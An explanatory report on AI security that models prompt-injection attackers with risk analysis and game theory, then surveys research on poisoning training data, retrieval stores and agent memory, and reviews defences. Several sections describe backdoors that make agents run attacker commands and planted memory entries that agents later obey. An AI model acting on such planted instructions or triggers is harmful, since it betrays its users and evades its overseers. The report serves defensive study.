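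### Simulating the attacker's decision

A firm may not want to plan for the worst kind of attacker if it has some idea how likely each kind is. *Adversarial Risk Analysis (Overview)* (Banks, Gallego and colleagues, 2020) describes a method for using that knowledge. The defender first writes out the attacker's problem: the available plans, the attacker's goals and knowledge, and the parts of the system the attacker can influence. The defender is unsure about most of this, and so assigns a probability distribution to each unknown.

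A computer then draws one possible attacker from those distributions, works out that attacker's best plan and repeats the process thousands of times. The share of simulated attackers who choose a plan becomes the estimated probability of that plan. Finally, the defender picks the defence with the lowest average loss:

average loss from a defence = (1 / K) × sum over K simulated attackers of the expected loss when each follows their own best plan

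Suppose the firm thinks there is a 70% chance that its attacker can practise on a copy of the assistant, and otherwise can test nothing. Of 1,000 simulated attackers, 700 can test the hidden note. About 420 of them find that it works and send it, while the other 280 go after the supplier database. The 300 who cannot test anything send the note and hope. The estimated probabilities are therefore 72% for B and 28% for A. The average losses are:

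- defending only B: (0.7 × €180,000) + (0.3 × €60,000) = €144,000
- defending both lightly: (0.7 × €144,000) + (0.3 × €120,000) = €136,800

Splitting is slightly better. If the firm thought the chance was only 50%, it should defend only B, because it would lose €120,000 that way and €132,000 by splitting. The two defences are equally good at 62.5%. The firm only needs to judge whether the chance is above or below that point, and checking how easily a stranger can buy the product can help it decide.

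Banks and colleagues separate three kinds of uncertainty. The first is chance in how an attack turns out, the second is about the attacker's goals, resources and beliefs, and the third is about how the attacker makes decisions. Some attackers calculate carefully, while others may just repeat what worked recently. The defender can assign a probability to each decision style, for example one-third to each of three styles.

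Estimating risk is harder when the attacker is also trying to predict the defender, because the defender then has to model the attacker's model of the defender, and so on. Banks and colleagues suggest stopping when there is no more information to add. They cite studies in which people rarely reasoned more than two levels deep, except in highly structured games such as chess.

They acknowledge that every version of the method takes significant effort, and that the attacker's choice is the hardest part to estimate. The method is also open to Brown and Cox's objection about knowledge. A firm can only assign probabilities to possibilities that somebody has thought of, such as an attacker having a copy of its assistant. It can't do this for a weakness that nobody at the firm has imagined, and the simulated attackers will never find that weakness either.

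### Committing to a defence that the attacker can see

The attacker in Brown and Cox's example wants only to succeed and doesn't care whether a defence has reduced the damage. A thief would care, because a smaller loss for the firm means a smaller gain for the thief. Stackelberg security games model an attacker who responds to the defence. The defender commits to a policy for dividing limited resources among targets, and the attacker observes the policy and then strikes wherever the return is highest. To choose a policy, the defender works out the attacker's best response to each one and picks the policy whose best response does the least harm.

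Suppose a thief can test neither plan and gains whatever the firm loses. If the firm defends only B, the hidden note (B) is worth €60,000 to the thief on average (0.6 × €100,000), but the attack on the database (A) is worth €300,000 (0.3 × €1 million), so the thief switches to A. Defending only B was the best choice against an attacker who ignored the defences, but against this thief it is much worse than splitting the budget, which limits the thief's average gain to €120,000.

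The firm can do a little better by being unpredictable. Each day it could draw at random, putting everything into B with a probability of 20% and splitting the budget otherwise. Then the two plans are worth the same to the thief:

- A: (0.2 × €300,000) + (0.8 × €60,000) = €108,000
- B: (0.2 × €60,000) + (0.8 × €120,000) = €108,000

No other mix of these defences gives a lower figure. The thief may know the 20% but must not learn the result of the day's draw, because a thief who did would wait for a day when the firm was guarding only B, attack through the database and expect to take €300,000.

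Security agencies have used these games for years. Kim, Choo and colleagues (2026), in *Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation*, cite patrol planning by the US Federal Air Marshals Service, the US Coast Guard and Los Angeles International Airport, and report that the games have saved the US government more than $100 million. The paper proposes three uses for them in AI.

The most developed proposal, from Kim and colleagues, concerns human feedback. Many developers train language models on the judgements of hired raters, who say which of two answers is better, and a malicious rater can submit slanted judgements. A filter with a fixed threshold encourages that rater to stay just below it. The proposal is that developers commit to random re-checks, concentrated on the judgements that most influence the model. The rater might learn roughly who gets checked, but not which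 judgements are safe to falsify.

They would also use the games to divide scarce reviewers among subjects before a model's release. Errors in code may be frequent but minor, while errors in medicine are rarer and far more harmful, and an attacker may prefer whichever subject gets the least attention. Finally, a company that runs several models of varying reliability could assign tasks among them on the assumption that attackers will aim at the weakest.

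Kim and colleagues ran no experiments, and they name serious obstacles. An airport has a fixed number of checkpoints, whereas people can ask a language model to do almost anything, so it is hard even to list the targets. The defender must also estimate how much harm each slanted judgement would cause, with noisy data and raters who may be colluding. There is little data on how real attackers behave. Kim and colleagues assume that an attacker sees the whole policy. They admit this will seldom be true, but consider the assumption cautious, because a policy that holds up when partly leaked should also hold up when attackers know less. Banks and colleagues, by contrast, criticize game theory in general for tending to assume the most damaging opponent possible, which leads to expensive protection against people who are often less ruthless and calculating.

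A visible commitment can also deter attackers. Brown and Cox note that deterrence matters a great deal in security, though it has no role in the safety of machines, and that a defender can sometimes discourage an attack by revealing credible information about its countermeasures. In the example, a thief who would have to spend €150,000 on an attack would go ahead if the firm defended only B but stay away if it split its budget. Deterrence works best against elaborate plans, such as running a few dozen bank accounts for months to poison a fraud model. A hidden note in an invoice costs so little to write that a defence would have to remove nearly all the profit to deter a thief.

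Brown and Cox also warn of the reverse effect, arguing that US government backing for terrorism insurance gives owners less reason to protect their buildings and power plants, which may leave attackers with more attractive targets. Insurance that covered every payment an AI system misdirected could similarly give the firms using that system less reason to protect it.

### What a low incident count can show

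Whichever method a firm uses, it will want evidence about real attackers, such as records of past incidents. There are few such records for prompt injection. On 4 August 2026, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation, published a new edition of its list of the ten biggest risks for applications built on language models. *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (Coker, 2026) reports that prompt injection ranked first for the third year in a row, though it would not have made the top ten on recorded incidents alone.

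According to Cyber Security News, OWASP collected 7,714 incidents from public databases, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify. It based about 25% of its risk ranking on this incident data and the other 75% on a vote among practitioners. The two differed on misinformation, meaning false output that people or systems act on, which was among the most common risks in the incident data but finished only seventh in the ranking.

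OWASP explains the low count of prompt injections by saying, "Teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database." Invicti, a security company, reports that OWASP's document calls this a "defense effect". Advait Patel, an engineer who created a tool for OWASP, goes further. In comments to ReversingLabs, another security company, he treats the low count as a sign that the defences are working.

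This could well be right, but the count cannot establish it. The number of incidents in a public database is a product of several factors:

published incidents = attempts × share that succeed × share that victims recognise × share that victims report

Three invented cases show how different the underlying situations can be:

| Situation | Attempts | Successes | Recognised by victims | Published |
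|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defences work | 100,000 | 20 | 10 | 5 |
| Attacks stay hidden | 1,000 | 200 | 10 | 5 |
| Attacks do not yet pay | 20 | 10 | 10 | 5 |

A count of five published incidents doesn't show whether attackers have failed 99,980 times or have hardly tried, so it would be wrong to conclude from it that prompt injection is a minor risk. But someone who would call prompt injection dangerous whether there were many incidents or few is not using the incidents as evidence.

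Other evidence could distinguish the three cases. If defences are stopping attacks, firms should have logged many blocked attempts. If attacks are going undetected, investigators who search old records should keep finding them. If attacks are not yet worthwhile for attackers, both the logs and the old records should contain very few, but paid testers should still break in easily.

Some prompt injections are probably in the database under the wrong category. If a firm never found the note hidden in an invoice, it would report that its AI system got an account number wrong, and a classifier could reasonably file that under misinformation. How visible an attack is also depends on what the attacker takes. An unpaid supplier will complain within weeks, so if few firms report large stolen payments, there have probably been few. But when an attacker copies a mailbox, the owner still has all the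 emails and may never notice.

Profit may matter even more. Suppose an attack on one firm's assistant takes €2,000 of work and succeeds 5% of the time. If the assistant can pay out at most €10,000 without approval, the attacker can expect to take €500, which is less than the attack costs. If the firm raises the limit to €100,000, the expected take rises to €5,000 and the attack becomes profitable. Incidents could go from almost none to a great many without the assistant becoming any easier to fool. An incident count from the years when most assistants could only produce text is therefore a poor guide to the risk for agents that can make payments. The voters seem to have had this in mind when they moved "excessive agency", the risk of giving a model too much power to act, from sixth place to third.

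The vote also has weaknesses. Practitioners had seen prompt injection at the top of earlier lists, and many of them work on defending against it, so their agreement is not entirely independent evidence. Their concern does have a technical basis. *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026) reports that OWASP's Ariel Fogel told a conference in June that prompt injection was still an "unresolved problem" in the architecture of generative AI. The ranking is also public, like the self-defeating ranking in Brown and Cox's first example. An attacker who assumes that defenders are focused on the top few risks might choose one further down, such as data and model poisoning, which SC Media lists fifth.

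Coker reports that OWASP's main advice on prompt injection is for developers to assume that the model will eventually follow an attacker's instructions, and to restrict what it can do when that happens. A firm can accept this advice however it interprets the count, and without estimating the probability of an attack, but it will still need at least a rough estimate to decide how much the restrictions are worth.

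## How poisoned data enters training sets, document stores and memory

Poisoned data can affect a language model for months, whereas a hidden note in an invoice usually affects only that invoice. Data reaches a model by four main routes, and outsiders can insert data through all of them.

| Route | Who can write to it | How long the poison lasts | Who might notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages collected for training | Anyone who can publish or comment online | As long as the model is in use, unless later training weakens it | Few people, since standard tests can look normal |
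| Fine-tuning and preference data | Contractors, raters, staff, sometimes customers | The same | Someone who audits the contributors, or a victim |
| Documents retrieved to answer a question | Anyone with editing rights, or anyone at all if the assistant searches the web | Until someone corrects or deletes the document | A user who reads the sources |
| An agent's saved memory | Anyone whose emails, pages or files the agent reads | Until someone deletes the entry and any copies | A user who opens the list of memories |

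### The 250-document study

Pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a language model, mostly uses text from the public web. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2023 estimate that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of the Wikipedia text in a training set, or about 0.27% of one widely used collection. It was less clear how much poisoned text an attacker would need. Earlier experiments had assumed a fixed percentage of the training set, such as 0.1%, which would make large models harder to poison than small ones because they are trained on more text.

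Souly and colleagues, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, tested the assumption in a study published in October 2025. They trained models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), using about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a standard ratio for using computing power efficiently. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double that amount, so the training sets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each set at random positions and ran every combination three times, which made 72 models.

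The backdoor was meant to make a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The researchers measured how much the trigger raised the perplexity, or unpredictability, of each model's output, and counted a rise of more than 50 as a successful attack. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, but with 100 the attack failed. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as a 600-million-parameter model with the standard ratio of training text to parameters, and this gave it no extra protection.

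A second set of experiments used a different backdoor, which switched the model's output from English to German. The researchers took a half-trained model with 6.9 billion parameters and continued training it on data that was 0.1% to 5% poisoned. Success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen, whatever the percentage. Further training on clean text alone slowly weakened the backdoor.

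### Why a percentage limit misleads

Suppose a developer considers a training set safe if no more than 0.001% of it is poisoned. The poisoned documents in the main experiment averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them total 420,000 tokens. The last row of the table uses a training set of 2 trillion tokens, which is the amount Meta used to train the largest version of Llama 2, according to TechSpot.

| Model | Training tokens | Share taken up by 250 documents | Poisoned documents that fit under a 0.001% limit |
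|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million parameters, half the usual text | 6 billion | 0.007% | 35 |
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 71 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | 238 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 833 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 1,547 |
| Llama 2, 70 billion | 2 trillion | 0.00002% | 11,904 |

The developer applies the same rule to every model, but the limit becomes looser as the models grow. For the smallest models it is strict enough, because it allows fewer than 100 poisoned documents, and the attack failed with 100. At 13 billion parameters it allows six times as many as the attacker needs. If 250 documents were also enough for a model the size of Llama 2, which is well beyond what the experiments covered, the limit would allow 48 times as many as needed.

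Spot checks are also unlikely to catch a small number of poisoned documents in a large collection. If 250 poisoned documents are among 400 million, a reviewer who reads 10,000 at random has about a 0.6% chance of seeing any of them. It makes more sense to ask how many documents a single outsider could have contributed.

Adding clean data can help the attacker. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found that models trained further on a small set of poisoned examples sometimes failed to learn the backdoor, but learned it reliably when the same examples were mixed with clean ones of the same task and format. Their explanation is that if every example has both the trigger and the bad behaviour, the model may not learn that the trigger matters. Clean examples show it what happens when the trigger is missing. A reviewer who judges examples one at a time can miss this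 effect, because it depends on what else is in the set.

### Getting documents into a real training set

Souly and colleagues placed the poison in the training data themselves. A real attacker has to get it past crawlers, which collect web pages, and filters, which discard most of what the crawlers collect. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated the odds for someone who posts comments on other people's websites. They looked for comment sections on 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and then simulated the later steps without posting anything on real sites:

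chance of inclusion = 3.4% of pages have comments × 71.9% of comments survive text extraction × 5.5% survive filtering ≈ 0.13%

At that rate, an attacker who wanted 250 poisoned pages in the training set would have to try to comment on roughly 190,000 pages. Graf and colleagues give a range of 100,000 to 1 million and consider it feasible with automated posting. If the attacker skipped pages without comment sections, about 6,300 comments would be enough on the same figures, provided the sites published them all and the crawler visited every page.

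But these comments averaged under 40 words, and the documents in the 250-document study were many times longer, so 250 short comments might not have the same effect. Graf and colleagues also tested only one set of filters, from an open project called Dolma 3, and the large AI companies may filter differently. Advertisements did not work for the attacker, because their text does not appear in the pages that such crawlers save.

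Some website owners use a tool called Nepenthes to trap AI crawlers in a maze of decoy pages. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) searched for these pages in FineWeb, a public training set. Common Crawl had captured 36 of them in the two crawls it examined, and one had reached FineWeb, among more than 443 million documents. That is close to the 3% survival rate the study measured when it reproduced the filtering. So deliberate junk does get through the filters at a low rate, even when its makers have no particular interest in passing them.

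### Whether a backdoor survives later training

After pretraining, developers train a model further on instructions, preferences and tasks, mostly with data they control more closely. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoor would survive this later training. They also acknowledge that they studied a narrow range of behaviours. Their backdoor made the model produce gibberish, which is of little use to an attacker who wants to steal something.

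Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a much more harmful backdoor, which makes an agent run an attacker's command on the user's computer. They trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned. They then trained each model to act as an agent, using only clean data, but the backdoor survived. With a trigger that can occur in the user's ordinary work, the largest model ran the command at least once in 32 attempts on 93% of test requests, compared with 52% and 13% for the smaller models. A rare trigger, which the attacker would have to plant where the agent reads it, worked on only about 10% of requests even in the largest model.

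This backdoor took 100 million tokens of poison, about 240 times as many as the 250 documents used to produce gibberish. The largest model still ran the command occasionally when the poison was cut to 500,000 tokens, or 0.0005% of the data. All three models trained on the same amount of text, so the experiment does not show whether a backdoor of this kind needs a fixed number of poisoned documents or a fixed share of the data.

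Graf and colleagues got a more reassuring result with a different kind of poison, comments that praised one brand over a rival, such as Citroën over Renault. In their largest model, with 1.3 billion parameters, poisoning 0.1% of the tokens raised the preference for the attacker's brand by 19 percentage points, but the increase fell to 2.6 points after clean instruction training. The difference may arise because ordinary training examples counteract a general bias, while a backdoor stays inactive unless the examples happen to contain its trigger.

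### Medical misinformation and standard benchmarks

Some poisoned data teaches a model false facts without using a trigger. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (*Nature Medicine*, January 2025), Alber, Yang and colleagues simulated this by replacing a small part of The Pile, a popular training set, with medical misinformation that another language model had written. TechSpot reports that they chose 60 topics in general medicine, neurosurgery and medications, and began by replacing 0.5% or 1% of the material on a field's topics. They then reduced the share to look for a harmless level.

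*Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, a review, reports that harmful answers rose by 4.8% when only 0.001% of all training tokens were replaced with poisoned data. TechSpot reports that over 7% of answers contained wrong information at the same level of poisoning. The increase is the more useful figure because models trained on clean data also make medical errors.

The standard benchmarks did not detect any of this. The poisoned models scored about as well as the clean ones on all five medical tests the researchers used. NYU Langone, the hospital system where several of them work, describes this as unexpected, since hospitals and developers rely on such tests to compare models. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions, and a poisoned model can answer those as well as a clean one while giving dangerous advice about something else. Hu and colleagues found the same with their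 backdoor. On general benchmarks, their largest poisoned models averaged 58.5% and the clean one 58.3%.

Checking the models' answers did work. Alber and colleagues compared the models' statements with a database of established medical relationships and caught 91.9% of the harmful content, though about one warning in five was a false alarm. The method needs a reliable database of facts, which medicine has but many other fields do not.

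TechSpot quotes the researchers' estimate that a similar attack on Llama 2 would take 40,000 articles, which would cost less than $100 to generate. That is 160 times as many as 250, but the two results are compatible. A false claim about a drug competes with all the true statements about that drug, so its share of the text on the subject probably matters, whereas a rare trigger has no competition. A percentage may therefore be a reasonable measure of exposure to misinformation on a particular topic, but it is a poor one for backdoors.

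### Fine-tuning and preference data

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples, often to adapt it to one job. Fewer people can write to this data than to the web, but each has more influence. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model to refuse harmful requests, but included poisoned examples that taught it to comply whenever a trigger appeared. The attack needed about the same number of poisoned examples whether the clean data contained 1,000 examples or 100,000.

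*Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) gives an idea of how many poisoned examples an attacker needs. Its fine-tuning set had 24,500 examples, 4,500 of which taught the model to refuse. Poisoning 2% of those refusals, or 90 examples, was enough for the trigger to work more than 90% of the time. A contractor could write 90 examples in a few days. A malicious rater can similarly poison preference data by picking the worse of two answers whenever the trigger appears.

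Those researchers also found that clean preference training switched the backdoor off. Hu and colleagues trained their agents on the same public collection of harmlessness judgements, but this had almost no effect on their backdoor (92% before and 91% after). This is probably because the judgements were about refusing harmful requests, which the first backdoor interfered with, and had nothing to do with commands typed into a computer. If so, a developer cannot count on routine clean training to remove a backdoor whose purpose is unknown.

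In hospitals, the people who can write to training data include radiology technicians, records staff and research coordinators. Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues (2026), in *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures*, work through eight hypothetical scenarios. In one, outsiders book appointments as fake patients and give scripted histories, which the software that writes up consultations adds to the records. The researchers estimate that in most scenarios the hospital would take at least six months to notice, and sometimes years. Errors that affect one group of patients can look like ordinary bias, and privacy law makes it harder to compare records across patients and institutions. The researchers rate their confidence as medium for five scenarios and low for three. Tests before deployment might not reveal poisoning, since *Adversarial prompt and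 fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* reports that poisoned fine-tuning data did not markedly lower scores on medical benchmarks.

### Documents that a model looks up

Many assistants use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG): when a user asks a question, they search a store of documents and pass the best matches to the model along with the question. The store may be a company's internal wiki, a supplier database or the whole web. An attacker who can add a document to it can change the model's answers without influencing its training. *TRIS* (2026), a paper on defending such stores, credits PoisonedRAG with the first systematic demonstration of this kind of attack. Five planted documents per question produced the attacker's answer more than 90% of the time.

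A large store offers little protection, because the model reads only the top matches. If an assistant retrieves the five best matches from a million documents, five planted documents may be everything the model sees on a question, even though they make up only 0.0005% of the store. An attacker may need only one. *ToxicRAG* (2026) describes an attack that plants one document per question, presenting a false answer as an update to the accepted one. This attack did better than the other attacks in 11 of 12 comparisons. *ToxicRAG* cautions that the tests used samples of the document collections, so the planted document had less competition than it would in a store of millions.

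A planted document affects everyone who asks the relevant question. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) notes that such a document can persist across questions and sessions. Once someone has found the document, repair is simpler than after poisoned training because the model itself has not been changed.

### What an agent remembers

Many agents save notes from one session for use in later ones. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an email that falsely claims the user prefers invoices to be forwarded to a certain address. An agent without memory might leak one invoice, but an agent that saves the false preference might forward every later invoice too, even after the email is gone.

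Early results on such attacks were alarming, but the test conditions favoured the attacker. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) cites a claimed success rate of over 95% for inserting false entries into memory, but objects that the tests were largely idealised. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) adds that the best-known attacks assumed direct access to the memory or the agent, which would require the user's password. The more realistic route is through material that the agent reads while working and then saves to memory on its own.

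Yang and colleagues tested this route on five memory systems. They gave agents sequences of office, travel, banking and messaging tasks, and added one malicious instruction to something the agent read during the first task. They then observed the later tasks without interfering again. They also tried a version of the instruction tuned to each memory system by trial and error.

| Memory system | Runs in which it stored the poison | Later tasks in which it retrieved the poison | Later tasks in which the agent obeyed | The same, with tuned poison |
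|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 99% | 90% | 21% | 44% |
| Graphiti | 98% | 33% | 8% | 9% |
| Letta | 99% | 65% | 15% | 46% |
| Mem0 | 61% | 57% | 8% | 21% |
| Memora | 98% | 86% | 20% | 30% |

Four of the systems stored the poisoned text nearly every time, and most of the difference between systems arose after storage. Graphiti often kept the full text but returned only short facts from it, which left out the instruction. A firm's choice of memory system therefore affects its security, even if it chooses for convenience.

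Because of the delay, a tester who stopped after the first session would have judged the attack nearly harmless. With tuned poison, agents using Graphiti obeyed in only 4% of the sessions in which they first read the instruction, but in 30% of runs they obeyed at least once later. *Hidden in Memory* (2026) also distinguishes memory poisoning from ordinary prompt injection by its delayed effect, and *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) reports that existing defences against prompt injection only partly cover memory poisoning.

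The poison also spread because an agent that obeyed the instruction sometimes saved a note about having done so, and several matching notes can make an instruction look like an established rule. In most of the systems, the effect faded over longer sequences of mixed tasks, but in Letta it was still at about 15% after more than 30 sessions. Earlier memories weakened the effect much more. When the agents started with about 50 earlier conversations in memory, they obeyed in at most 5% of later tasks, and in none with Letta. New agents with little in memory may therefore be the most exposed.

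Companies are already trying to plant recommendations in the memory of people's AI assistants. Microsoft (2026) reviewed links in email traffic over 60 days and found about 50 different prompts, from 31 companies, that attempted this. Many websites hid the prompts behind a "Summarize with AI" button. Clicking it sent the assistant a request for a summary along with an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. All 31 were real businesses, including one that sold security products. Microsoft does not say how many attempts worked, but it notes that few users would suspect a planted memory or know how to check for one.

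### The dispute over the Pravda network

An instruction to remember a company as a trusted source has an obvious purpose. The purpose of an ordinary article is rarely as clear, as a dispute over Russian propaganda shows. Pravda is a Moscow-based network of about 150 websites. According to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots*, the network published over 3.6 million articles in 2024, copied from sources such as Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers.

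In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported that leading chatbots repeated false claims from a Russian disinformation network in about a third of their answers. Sadeghi, who helped carry out the audit, says the network flooded the web so that AI models would absorb its claims. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) reports that the American Sunlight Project had warned a month earlier that the network seemed to be aimed more at chatbots than at human readers, a tactic the project called "LLM grooming".

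Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, found little support for this. They asked four chatbots 13 questions, four times each in Manchester and in Bern, for a total of 416 answers. Only 5% of the answers supported a false claim, and 8% cited a Pravda site, often with a warning. They attribute the citations to data voids, subjects on which reliable sources have published little, so a chatbot uses whatever it finds. UTS (2025), a commentary from an Australian university, cites these results and describes its own quick test, in which ChatGPT and Copilot rejected two of NewsGuard's false claims.

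The choice of questions explains part of the gap between a third and 5%. All 34 citations of Pravda came in answers to narrow questions about details that the mainstream press had not covered. The rate for these ten questions was 34 in 320, or about 11%, compared with 0 in 96 for the three questions about widely debunked claims. An auditor can therefore get a high or a low figure by changing the mix of questions. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* also criticises NewsGuard for not publishing its full set of questions, and for counting answers that identified a claim as disinformation together with answers that repeated it. The paper describes its own audit as small and preliminary, and the audit could not rule out that some of the false answers were hallucinations.

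Neither audit measures intent. A low success rate could mean that nobody was trying to influence chatbots, or that somebody was trying and doing it badly. Data voids don't settle the question either, because a propagandist could look for subjects that nobody else has covered and publish on them. Alyukov and colleagues accept that people sometimes create such voids artificially. Lawfare takes a middle position, that chatbots pick up some false stories by accident and others through deliberate attempts to corrupt them. Instructions to the network's staff, or payments tied to how often chatbots cite it, would be much better evidence of intent than any number of chatbot answers.

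Whether Pravda's content counts as data poisoning depends on that missing evidence, because the definition requires that someone planted the data to make the system behave as they wanted. If a regulator required companies to report only deliberate poisoning, a company whose chatbot cited Pravda could honestly say that it did not know whether the rule applied. The company could still judge the site unreliable and stop its chatbot from citing it, whatever the network's motive.

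## Protecting data before a model uses it

Poisoned data can look reliable, which makes it harder to exclude than data from an unreliable source. Most organisations already check their data, but mainly for accidental faults such as missing fields, stale entries, duplicates and values far outside the normal range.

The false account number in the supplier database would pass all of these checks. It has the right number of digits and belongs to a real bank account. It is also only three weeks old, while the genuine entries may not have changed for years, so a check for stale records would rate it above them. To catch it, the firm needs controls that work even when the data looks normal.

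*AI Data Security* covers both kinds of control. The US National Security Agency (NSA) published this guidance in May 2025 with the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the FBI and partner agencies in Australia, New Zealand and Britain. Some of its advice suits accidents better than attacks. For example, the agencies suggest that gradual change probably means drift and abrupt change probably means an attack. Under that rule, the fraudster who made 300 payments over several months would either go unnoticed or be mistaken for drift. The agencies also suggest adding clean data to outnumber false information. That may help against false facts, but the 250-document study later found that it does not help against a backdoor.

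### Provenance records

A provenance record shows where an item of data came from and who has changed it since. The agencies recommend keeping these records in a signed, append-only ledger, where people can add entries but cannot edit or delete old ones. If an engineer crops an image, the cropped version gets a new entry. Before each training run, the developer verifies the database's certificate. If the check fails, the developer aborts the run and audits the database.

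The ledger makes it very hard for one person to rewrite the data's history unnoticed, but an attacker can still supply bad data through a legitimate channel. The fraudster's 300 payments, for example, would have complete and accurate provenance records.

Once somebody notices the odd 37 cents, the bank can use its records to find every payment from the same few dozen accounts and remove them all before retraining. This works only if the bank recorded provenance for each account, rather than a general entry such as "customer payments, March".

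### Hashes and signatures

A cryptographic hash is a short code that a program computes from a file. Changing a single character of the file changes the code, and nobody can feasibly construct a different file with the same code.

Some image training sets, such as COYO-700M, are lists of links to pictures on other people's websites. When a site's domain name expires, anyone can buy it and replace the pictures. The agencies estimate that buying enough domains for an effective attack would cost roughly $1,000 in many cases, and as little as $60 for COYO-700M. To prevent this, the curator can publish a hash of each picture, and anyone who downloads the set can discard any that no longer match. A matching hash shows only that the picture is the one the curator saw, so it does not help if the attacker controlled the page before the curator visited it. Hashes also cannot protect a raw web crawl,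 which has no curated original to compare with.

An attacker who can replace a file may also be able to replace the hash published next to it. Digital signatures solve that problem. The supplier signs the file with a secret key, and anyone can verify the signature with the matching public key. The agencies want suppliers to sign original datasets and anyone who revises a dataset to sign the revision.

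Developers can sign finished models in the same way. Google (2025) recommends signing a model during training and verifying the signature whenever someone uploads it, deploys it or uses it to train another model. OpenSSF, an open-source security foundation, has published a standard format for such signatures. According to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, the company has used the format since March 2025 to sign all its own models in its NGC catalogue.

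A valid signature proves who supplied a file and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the supplier was honest or careful. Google states that its guarantee assumes the training infrastructure is trustworthy and uncompromised. A developer who unknowingly trained a model on poisoned documents would sign the backdoored model, and the signature would pass every check.

An attacker can also sign a bad model under their own name. Google (2023) discusses PoisonGPT, a demonstration in which researchers altered an open model to state a falsehood and published it under a name resembling the original developer's. According to Google, such a model would either fail verification or be traceable to the culprit. But tracing helps only if the signature leads to a real person, and a valid signature gives a buyer little protection unless the buyer also checks whose it is.

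### Component inventories

A software bill of materials is a list of a product's components. For an AI system, the list also needs to cover models and datasets. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published its first guidance on the minimum contents of such a list in May. The guidance is voluntary (Morgan Lewis, *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements*, 2026) and supplements the general minimum for software. CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), which 18 agencies issued in July, updates that general minimum. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Joint guidance on minimum elements for a software bill of materials* notes that it also applies to AI software and that buyers should request inventories from their suppliers.

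Like a bank's inventory of its models, the list helps a firm find every system that depends on a compromised dataset. But it contains only what the supplier knows about and chooses to declare. A poisoned blog comment would not be listed separately, because it would be part of a larger entry such as "Common Crawl".

### Write access and waiting periods

The most direct way to protect a document store is to limit who can write to it. A firm might allow only two clerks to change suppliers' bank details and log each change under the clerk's name. If the software enforces this, a stranger cannot plant a record directly. The attacker must steal a clerk's password, persuade a clerk to make the change or find another authorised writer. The AI agent itself may be an authorised writer if it can save what it reads to the store. Limiting write access does not protect an assistant from poisoned web pages,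 because no firm can restrict who writes to the web.

Delay can also protect data. Wikipedia releases copies of its text twice a month at known times, so an attacker can edit pages just before they are copied, leaving volunteers too little time to undo the changes. The agencies suggest copying pages in a random order, or freezing edits long enough for someone to review them. Both increase how long an attacker has to keep control of the text, but a longer wait doesn't stop a subtle edit that looks right to reviewers.

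The invoice firm could likewise hold every change of account number for a week and call the supplier on the phone number it already had. Waiting helps because the supplier knows the correct account number and wants to be paid. It would not have helped the bank, because the attacker owned the accounts at both ends.

Nobody reviews most of the web, so for crawled data the agencies suggest relying on agreement between websites, for example by trusting a picture's caption only if the two appear together on many sites. An attacker would then have to poison many sites, which is expensive for most people. But one owner can run many sites, as the Pravda network does. A developer would therefore have to count independent owners, which is much harder than counting domain names.

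### Anomaly filters

An anomaly filter removes the records in a dataset that differ most from the rest. The agencies recommend running one before each round of training. It can catch careless attackers, but an attacker can evade it by making each poisoned record resemble its neighbours.

In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) tested whether an attacker could influence a model through training data that had been filtered. They had one model write short answers to ordinary questions while favouring a subject such as the United Kingdom, then removed every answer in which they could detect the preference. Other models trained on the remaining answers still picked it up. After this training, GPT-4.1 named the United Kingdom about half the time when asked in 50 different ways to name a favourite.

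The researchers tried two reasonable filters, one that looked for unusual word frequencies and one that used a language model as a reviewer. Both caught every sample in an older kind of attack that inserts a strange word. In the new attack, neither caught more than 6% of the samples, about the same share as they wrongly flagged in clean data. The reviewer did hardly any better when given an exact description of how the attack worked and which subject the attack favoured. Using another model to reword every answer did not reliably stop the attack either.

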